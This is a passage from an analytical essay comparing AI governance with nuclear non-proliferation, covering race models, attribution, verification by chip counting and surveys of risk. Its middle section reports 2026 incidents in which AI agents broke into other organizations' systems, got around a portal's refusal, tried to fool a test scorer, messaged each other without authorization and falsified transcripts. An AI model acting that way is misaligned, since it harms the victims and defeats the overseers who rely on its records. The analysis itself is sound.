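INPO could sign up every American company with a nuclear plant because there were few of them, and a newcomer would have needed a license and years of construction before it ran a reactor. An agreement among AI developers would protect people only until a developer outside it caught up. Matching past AI models is getting easier, but matching the best current ones is getting more expensive. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to. Critics of the nuclear comparison therefore oversimplify both cases when they say outsiders would catch up quickly because AI is easy to enter and nuclear weapons are hard to build.

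### Kennedy's forecast

There were six nuclear powers in 1970 and seven in 1975, and there are nine today, fewer than President Kennedy feared. At a news conference in March 1963, when there were four, he said he feared there would be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) also quotes him as saying the number might reach 25 in the 1970s.

Kennedy was relying on a secret study by his defense secretary, Robert McNamara. According to Robichaud's history in Asterisk, the study named eight states that might have the bomb by 1973. China and Israel built one by then, India and South Africa built one later, and Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden never did. McNamara also thought the cost might fall by a factor of two to five, which would let many more countries follow.

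Robichaud concludes that the great majority of states weighed the costs and benefits of the bomb and decided against it, and that almost all of them kept to that decision. Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to build the bomb had yet resisted the temptation, and forecasters of the time mostly assumed that a country would build it once it could. The ability did spread, partly because the United States exported civilian nuclear technology, and about two dozen countries still keep some of that ability as a hedge.

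Technical barriers still affected states' decisions about whether to seek a bomb. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the plants that produce them need special equipment. After India's test in 1974, exporting countries agreed on which nuclear items required international safeguards, which made a weapons program slower, more expensive and riskier. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. These obstacles were enough to deter states with a mild interest in the bomb, but they did not stop determined states such as North Korea and Pakistan, whose leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had said his people would eat grass or leaves if necessary to get one.

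The reasons for declining to build nuclear weapons don't carry over well to AI. Most countries could forgo nuclear weapons without losing much, since the weapons have few uses and an ally's arsenal could protect them. A company that forgoes advanced AI gives up a product that many people want to buy. The closest equivalent to an ally's protection is probably paying to use someone else's model, as most companies and governments already do. This works only while the owners of the best models keep selling access on acceptable terms.

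Limiting the number of nuclear states also did little to restrain the ones that already had the bomb. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

### The falling cost of catching up

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no ingredient that a few countries can keep from everyone else, as they can with plutonium or enriched uranium. The closest thing is advanced computer chips, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers to China, and better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. A trained model is software, so copying it costs almost nothing.

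The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability has fallen fast. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language performance halved about every eight months. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30 models trained at about the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023 as its most advanced model.

If a capability costs $1 billion to develop today and the cost falls threefold each year, it will cost about $12 million after four years. The Epoch AI estimate puts the halving time anywhere from 5 to 14 months. If the cost halves every 14 months, the capability would still cost about $93 million after four years, which only a well-funded company could pay. If it halves every 5 months, the capability would cost about $1.3 million, which many university departments could raise.

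Some newcomers don't need to train a model, because anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight one. In May 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. By comparison, the United States was the only nuclear-armed state for four years. A developer can't take back parameters it has published, whereas a government that has exported a reactor can at least stop supplying fuel.

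Newcomers may also have an advantage if the public or the government expects less of them. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) compares an established AI company that has unlimited data with a new one that has little. The new company can still enter the market if it faces a strictly weaker safety requirement. If entry works this way in practice, developers who join late will tend to be less careful.

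Some companies that could enter may wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can push companies to deploy too early, but that they may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. In the paper's model, competition can therefore produce too little entry as well as a race to the bottom.

### The rising cost of the frontier

The cost of training the most advanced models has risen nearly as fast as the cost of reproducing older capabilities has fallen. According to another Epoch AI estimate, from 2024, the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If both trends continued, a developer that spends $1 billion to train a leading model today would need about $33 billion to train one in four years, but could then reproduce today's model for $12 million.

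Computing clusters have grown too. In March 2025 the largest known one, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, had about 200,000 chips, which had cost around $7 billion. Epoch AI found that the hardware cost of leading clusters was doubling every year. At that rate, the leading cluster would cost roughly $20 billion by late 2026.

At this scale, chips are more like fissile material than AI Frontiers suggests. Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. A smuggler might supply enough chips to copy last year's model, but acquiring hundreds of thousands unnoticed would be much harder. AI Frontiers predicts that Chinese companies will eventually replace these suppliers, so the barrier may be temporary.

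Somewhere between three and perhaps a dozen developers are near the top, depending on how far behind one can be and still count. Five American developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed a joint safety accord in September 2026, and several Chinese companies are not far behind them. The number of nuclear-armed states, nine, falls within the same range.

### Where the danger begins

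If AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability, more actors will be able to reach that level each year, whatever the leaders do, because the cost of catching up is falling. Dangerous AI would then spread more like the rapid nuclear proliferation Kennedy feared than the slower spread that followed. In the example above, a pause by everyone who can spend $1 billion would keep the capability from developers with $12 million for at most four years. In practice the delay might be longer, because newcomers would have less published work from the leaders to learn from, but it could also be only months if someone released a model with that capability.

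If only the most advanced systems are dangerous, the rising cost of building them matters more. Older systems might pose little danger if defenders always had better AI than the systems they were defending against. For example, a year-old system that escaped its developer's control would have to outwit security teams equipped with newer models, so it might do little harm. Few actors could then cause a catastrophe, and Shah's hope that others could persuade them individually would be more realistic.

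An agreement among frontier developers could cover much of the risk from a system that escapes control but leave out much of the risk from one that helps somebody make a biological weapon. Computer security can improve along with AI, but people won't become less vulnerable to a new virus just because the latest models are better.

### What more developers do in models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Economists and philosophers who have modeled this trade-off disagree about whether more competitors make it worse.

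*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose skill minus safety level is highest wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

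Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team at safety level *s* cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so safety falls as the number of teams rises. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.)

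With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 6 | Five teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

When μ is 1, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in skill by abandoning all precautions, and adding teams increases the danger in every row. When μ is 6, skill matters much more than skipping precautions. Adding teams then reduces the danger if each team knows only its own skill, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

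Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains, in an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that staying out of the race wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe, which is much the same explanation as for Tan's suicide region.

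The critical number also affects policy. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety. So a government that limited computing power in an industry with only two or three developers might increase the risk.

One of those three economists had earlier reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) presents a model in which each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, but everyone suffers a catastrophe if the loosest developer crosses an unknown threshold. All the developers end up equally loose, because one that is stricter than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer.

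Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, the risk rises in proportion to looseness, and a developer that is 10% looser than a rival is about 17 times as likely to win. Polborn's formula then gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two developers and 21% with ten. The chance is lower with ten because a slight loosening is less likely to win the prize in a larger field, while each developer's loss from a catastrophe is the same.

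The second figure is too low, though, because the formula only tests whether a developer would gain from a tiny loosening. With ten developers, one would gain substantially from a loosening of about 10%. Under Polborn's full condition for an equilibrium, the lowest risk that ten developers could sustain is about 34%. Adding developers still lowers the risk in this example, but by much less than the formula predicts, and only if the newcomers are no more eager to win than the existing developers. If a third developer values the prize twice as much as the first two, the risk rises from 42% to 56%, because the most eager developer determines the risk everyone faces.

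Armstrong and colleagues disagree with Polborn mainly because they make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team's carelessness matters only if it wins. Each team is less likely to win in a crowded field, so it has less reason to be careful. In Polborn's model, the least careful developer endangers everyone whether or not it wins, which seems more realistic for companies that all release powerful systems. But Polborn also assumes that only the least careful developer matters, so ten equally careful developers are no more likely to cause an accident than one. If their accidents were independent, as in the earlier example of ten developers with a 10% risk each, the total risk would be much higher.

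### Three labs racing through a takeoff

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much competition speeds up development, and why. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. If no catastrophe occurs, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

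| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

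The common rule is the single research share that would be best for all the labs together. It doesn't count losses to anyone else, so a government that cared about the public might choose an even slower pace.

Gan warns that these numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability, then set the strength of the contest to produce that split. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, or the takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest would produce that split. The table therefore shows how large the effect of competition could be if AI is very dangerous, but it is not evidence that AI is very dangerous.

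In the model, labs race for two reasons that don't apply under a common rule. First, a lab that arrives sooner takes part of the prize from its rivals. Second, a lab doesn't take into account the hazard its speed imposes on them. When one of three labs slows down, it bears the full loss from its own delay, but the hazard falls by only a third as much as it would if all three slowed.

Gan measures both by how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, before a lab will accept the delay. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces that total by at least 0.0025, which makes up for receiving profits later. A racing lab needs a reduction of about 0.083, including 0.005 for uncounted hazard and 0.075 for the contest.

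The contest's share of the risk depends on which cause Gan removes first. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, and removing the contest first achieves 63 of them, or 91%. If labs instead start by counting all the hazard from their own research, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest explains only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because each cause makes the other worse. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed from 75% to 25%, that average falls to 44%, so uncounted hazard becomes the larger cause.

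The rows for two to five labs assume that the industry's total hazard at any given speed stays the same, however many labs share it. As labs join, each accounts for less of the danger and has more rivals to beat, so all of them race harder. If each lab instead brings its own fixed hazard, individual labs may slow down as others join. With three labs, each needs a reduction of about 0.083 to accept a month's delay, but with five, each needs only 0.075, because it has less to gain from a contest with so many rivals. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs, because there are more sources of danger.

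In this model, if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, all their research would advance the same shared technology. No lab could get ahead, so they would slow down to the pace of the common rule. Real releases are late and incomplete, so the labs would still compete to some extent. These releases also reach outsiders and make it easier for new actors to enter, which matters if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability.

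If only one lab slows to the common rule's pace, its two rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about 27% of the one the common rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. In the more hopeful Harris School account, a firm's credible commitment to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too and can leave all of them better off.

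In Gan's model, whether labs slow down when a competitor does depends partly on how many labs there are. When one of several equal labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a lab keeps without winning it, where *N* is the number of labs. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, it has to be worth more than three times what a lab keeps without winning, with four more than eight times, and with five more than fifteen times.

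## Attribution of harm and observation of rivals

Claims that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons often conflate attributing harm with observing rivals, which requires different evidence. Attribution means identifying whose system caused a harm after it has happened, and a company or government must do this before it can demand compensation for an accident. Observation means seeing what a rival is building before it harms anyone, and a lab can respond to a competitor's slowdown only if it can see that the competitor has slowed down.

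### Tracing a nuclear attack

A missile attack is fairly easy to trace. American satellites have watched for the hot exhaust of missile launches since the early 1970s, and radars can then track the warheads. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the target's government should know where it came from before it lands. Satellites can't show who owns a submarine that fires from the open ocean, but few states have such submarines.

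A bomb that arrives by truck or ship has no flight path, so investigators would have to rely on nuclear forensics, the analysis of radioactive material to find out where it came from. The mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights) in the debris can show whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium and give clues about how that material was made. Scientists would compare the results with what they know about each country's reactors and enrichment plants. This could take weeks and might only shorten the list of suspects. It also couldn't show whether a government had handed over the material or lost it to thieves.

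Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013) that a government that gave terrorists a nuclear weapon could not count on staying anonymous. In the decade of terrorist attacks they examined, investigators identified the perpetrators of 97% of attacks on the United States or a major ally that killed at least ten people. Tracing a terrorist group to its sponsor would not be hard either, because few states sponsor terrorism, few groups have several sponsors, and Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them.

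These were all conventional attacks, and a group with a nuclear bomb might try harder to hide. But most of the argument depends on there being few suspects, and better hiding wouldn't increase their number.

### Break-ins by developers' own agents

In 2026, AI agents from three developers got into other organizations' computer systems without permission. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running programs or using websites.) The developers had not told the agents to do this, so these cases show how attribution works when harm is accidental.

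| Developer | Whose systems | When | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organizations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on July 30 | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Google | Three companies | May | Confirmation came about September 19 | About four months |
| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | OpenAI told the government on September 10 | 84 days |
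| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible | 9 days from the start |

Anadolu Agency covered the Anthropic cases in its July article *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. There is less evidence for the Google case. The regional Ukrainian news site bzh.life mentions it briefly in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* and calls it the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's cases go back to April.

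Much more is public about the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intruder itself, reported the attack to law enforcement, and used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. But according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know which model was behind the attack. It thought the attacker might be using a commercial model whose restrictions had been bypassed, or an open-weight model that had none. Both guesses were wrong. The agents were OpenAI's and were running in one of OpenAI's own tests.

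OpenAI did not know this either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led its staff to agents misbehaving on OpenAI's network, but they saw no link to Hugging Face at first. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the two companies made the connection on July 20. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

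The companies needed each other's records to be confident of the link. Some of the evidence was also on other companies' machines. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction of about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, which drew on logs from an outside server that the agents had used. Luck also helped, because the alert on July 19 came from activity that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, though the server name would probably have led Hugging Face to OpenAI eventually.

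OpenAI could have known much earlier. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw agents sending each other unauthorized messages and reaching the internet. When OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, those in charge of it did not grasp how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but was not using it on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the current version of that software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

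In the Australian case, the victim did not notice the breach. An OpenAI agent was looking up figures on public medical spending when the Medicare portal refused it some information, and the agent gained access anyway. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in a review it started after the Hugging Face attack. The agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

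The Australian government believes that OpenAI knew about the breach by August, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. If so, OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to discover it, then between ten days and six weeks to report it. OpenAI sent the first notice to a general email inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will also ask why the government's systems failed to detect the breach.

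A government would know that a nuclear bomb had exploded on its territory without being told. In the Medicare case, the government learned of the incident, and who had caused it, from the company responsible.

### From the culprit to the cause

It took longer to establish which model had attacked Hugging Face, and why. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to one of its commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and to a more capable "pre-release" model, and described the agents as trying to steal the solutions to their test. A week later it said the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

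Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Keeping the answers somewhere safer would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for breaking in. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

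Wijk and his coauthors spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts but could remove non-public information from what they published. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Their investigation covered the agents' behavior mainly between July 7 and 13 and did not include checking OpenAI's own report.

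They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes were small, and when the agents' reasoning mentioned a purpose, it was to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. Even so, an AI agent may be able to alter the main record of what it did, a problem nuclear forensics doesn't have because plutonium can't alter its own isotopes.

METR has since documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data. Without that access, outsiders can confirm what a company's agents did but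 have to rely largely on the company to explain why.

### Where attribution matters

A developer that fears its AI system could kill everyone has the same reason to be careful whether or not anyone could trace the disaster to it, because the developer would die too. On this point, the shared downside works better for AI than retaliation does for nuclear weapons. A state that could attack anonymously would have much less reason to fear retaliation, which is why Lieber and Press took the possibility so seriously.

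Most accidents will be smaller, and much of the harm will fall on people other than the developer. Courts can't order compensation and governments can't impose sanctions unless they know who is responsible. OpenAI would probably have faced no consequences for the Medicare breach if it had kept quiet.

That makes penalties hard to design. Suppose a government fines a developer *R* for an accident it reports and *P* for one it conceals but the government later discovers. If the chance of discovery is *f*, a developer that cares only about money will report the accident when *R* is less than *fP*. With a 10% chance of discovery, the fine for a concealed accident has to be more than ten times the fine for a reported one. Raising only the fine for reported accidents would give developers more reason to hide them.

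Attribution also matters when companies agree to pause development. If only two companies have agreed and one discovers a violation, it knows the other is responsible. With five companies, the honest ones have to identify the cheat before they can cut off its chip supplies or exclude it from a joint project. They could resume the race without knowing who cheated, but that would punish all five companies.

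Shah's optimism relied on AI systems failing in small ways first, but a company can't learn much from a failure it doesn't recognize as its own. For nine days in July, the company best placed to correct the fault did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

For now, such a sophisticated attack has few possible suspects, much as nuclear terrorism does. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. Once anyone can download such a model, investigators who identify the model used in an attack will learn little about who was running it.

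### Seeing what a rival is building

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949, without announcing it. Over the following days and weeks, American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles on paper filters, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Some senior American officials doubted that their country had lost its nuclear monopoly until they saw further evidence. President Truman announced the test on September 23.

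The filters worked because a nuclear test releases a mixture of materials that nothing else produces. But the filters could only show that the Soviet Union had already succeeded. American intelligence had followed the preceding work so poorly that a CIA estimate of September 20, three weeks after the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Observation improved greatly once satellites could photograph missile silos and bomber bases, and arms control agreements from 1972 onward relied on these satellites.

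The Modern War Institute doubts that superintelligence will have an equivalent of the paper filters. Governments may not be able to tell when a rival has crossed the threshold, or when its AI systems have begun to improve themselves. There may be no clear threshold, in which case people would only gradually come to accept that a system is superintelligent. The article cites US surprise at the Chinese company DeepSeek's low-cost models as a recent case of misjudging a rival. An agreement to stop "before superintelligence" would therefore leave a lot of room for honest disagreement about whether someone had broken it.

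Rivals also can't see models that a company keeps to itself, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI began training it in May or June, and only a few of its staff used it. The public first heard of it on July 21, and only because it had attacked another company. In the race model with hidden capabilities, that sort of delay lets a company build a lead while it appears to be keeping a pause.

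Even full access to a rival's AI might not reveal what it can do. OpenAI had the model, the logs and staff who had seen the warning signs, and it still underestimated what the agents could do together. An inspector from a rival company or government could hardly have done better from outside. AI differs in this way from a missile silo, because the silo's owner knows what is in it.

### Counting chips

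If outsiders can't measure what an AI system can do, they may still be able to monitor the computing power that goes into it. Katzke and Futerman argue that states could use such monitoring to verify an agreement not to build superintelligence. They draw on two studies of why arms control is rare. Coe and Vaynman found that inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without exposing its military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe added that this is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is already in use throughout the economy and armed forces.

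Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests, so a treaty covering all of it would probably fail. They think a superintelligence project would be different. It would need the largest data centers, filled with recognizable AI chips, and satellites could see their construction. Nobody would depend on superintelligence yet because it would not exist. States could also keep military AI systems in separate buildings, so that inspectors would be less likely to learn secrets. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips would provide more evidence.

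Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is a more detailed proposal for inspecting chips. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of part of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the saved copies came from training runs it had declared. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

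Random sampling can be effective even when inspectors check few chips. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its chips for a forbidden training run, and each of those chips keeps a usable record. If inspectors check 300 chips, the chance that at least one comes from the forbidden run is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, whether the developer has a hundred thousand chips or a million. But if there is an even chance that a cheating developer would use undeclared chips instead, the chance of detection falls to about 48%.

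Katzke and Futerman think imperfect detection would be enough, because each state prefers joint restraint and needs only moderate confidence in the other. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the payoffs are 2 and 0, but their table seems to give the 2 to the state that holds back, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. Their argument requires the 2 to go to the state that races. In that case, if *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

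That low figure depends on how bad it is to be the only one holding back. Katzke and Futerman assume elsewhere that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes. If holding back alone is worth −100 instead of 0, the required confidence rises to about 93%. They could answer that a race may end just as badly. If joint racing is worth −90 and holding back alone is still worth −100, the required confidence falls to 56%.

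Inspections can supply some of this confidence. Consider a state that initially thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as to comply. After a clean inspection that had a 95% chance of catching a cheat, it would be about 95% confident that its rival is complying. If the chance were 48%, it would be only about 66% confident, which is enough for the first and third sets of payoffs but not for the second. The claim that verification "could be far from perfect" may therefore be true, but it depends on payoffs that nobody knows.

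The claim that a superintelligence project would stand out is harder to defend. The companies that run the largest data centers use them to build commercial products, and those products are the most likely route to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman themselves recommend that the treaty cover all projects that develop frontier general-purpose systems. Such a treaty would restrict some of the most valuable civilian AI, so states would lose much more by signing it than by giving up a separate military program.

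The size of a project also reveals little about what its system can do. OpenAI's prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company had trained it to be more persistent and to work better with other agents. A rival would not have seen this difference in satellite images or chip counts.

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge two further problems in a footnote. Developers might learn to spread a training run over many smaller data centers, and better methods might greatly reduce the computing power that superintelligence requires. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimated for language models, a developer two years from now could match today's results with an eighth of the computing power. A treaty would have to keep lowering its computing limit, and each reduction would bring more civilian projects under inspection.

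A limit on new training runs would leave existing models in use. The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing models, and an inspector who checked only for forbidden training runs would have had no reason to intervene.

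## How differently the actors judge the risk

OpenAI underestimated its own agents despite having all the evidence about them, so it is unsurprising that people with less evidence disagree about how dangerous AI is. The disagreement matters because a developer will hold back for fear of catastrophe only if it believes that going ahead might cause one. This has been less of a problem among nuclear-armed states, whose leaders mostly agree about what a nuclear war would do to them.

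### What leaders could foresee

The Harvard Nuclear Study Group, whose members included Joseph Nye and Waltz's later critic Scott Sagan, called this foresight the "crystal ball effect" in *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983). In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) suggests that the leaders of August 1914 might not have gone to war if they had seen a picture of 1918, with tens of millions dead, four empires destroyed and their own thrones lost. Nuclear weapons give leaders that kind of picture in advance. Nye adds that accidents or careless handling can shatter the crystal ball, since knowing what a war would do doesn't prevent a false alarm.

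Leaders could foresee what a nuclear war would be like, but not how likely one was. In 1960 the British writer C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two, while others thought deterrence was fairly stable. These disagreements did little to weaken deterrence, because a leader deciding whether to attack mainly needs to know what will happen if he does. AI developers, by contrast, disagree about what will happen if they go ahead with development.

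Even nuclear states took time to agree on how bad a nuclear war would be. Mao Zedong told an American journalist in 1946 that the atom bomb was a "paper tiger". In Moscow in 1957 he said that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and imperialism would be gone. Some of this was probably bluster from a leader who had no bomb yet. The Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, warned in March 1954 that a new world war would end civilization. By late April, under pressure from his colleagues, he was saying that it would end only capitalism.

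Governments were also slow to recognize, or to admit, the danger of fallout. In 1954 the Castle Bravo test dropped radioactive debris on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's 23 crew died. The US Atomic Energy Commission took nearly a year to tell the public that the test had contaminated about 7,000 square miles badly enough to threaten the lives of anyone who stayed there. By then almost ten years had passed since Hiroshima. The nuclear powers reached their common view of the weapon after seeing two ruined cities and measuring the effects of many tests, while AI developers have nothing comparable to measure.

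### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Three questions were about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period | Median answer | Mean answer |
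|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

The median in the third row should not be higher than the one in the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered each question, and the difference in wording seems to have been enough to double the median. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and AI has improved a lot since then. These problems make the survey weak evidence of how large the risk is, though it is still good evidence that researchers disagree widely.

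The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar spread in a forecasting tournament it ran in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. For an AI disaster that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. The participants debated for months, but neither group persuaded the other.

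The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics for a longer discussion, which it described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics with about 0.1%. But when the question covered a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things might go wrong. Someone who expects trouble in two hundred years has little reason to delay a model this year.

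Suppose two developers both think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning the race would be good. In the two-player race to superintelligence, each should hold back when the risk is above 10%, provided its rival does too. A developer that agreed with the worried group would wait, while one that agreed with the median researcher's estimate of 5% would go ahead, even though both have the same preferences.

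### What the people in charge have said

Company leaders, rather than researchers and forecasters, decide when to release a system. In 2023 several of them signed a one-sentence statement, quoted by Tan, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

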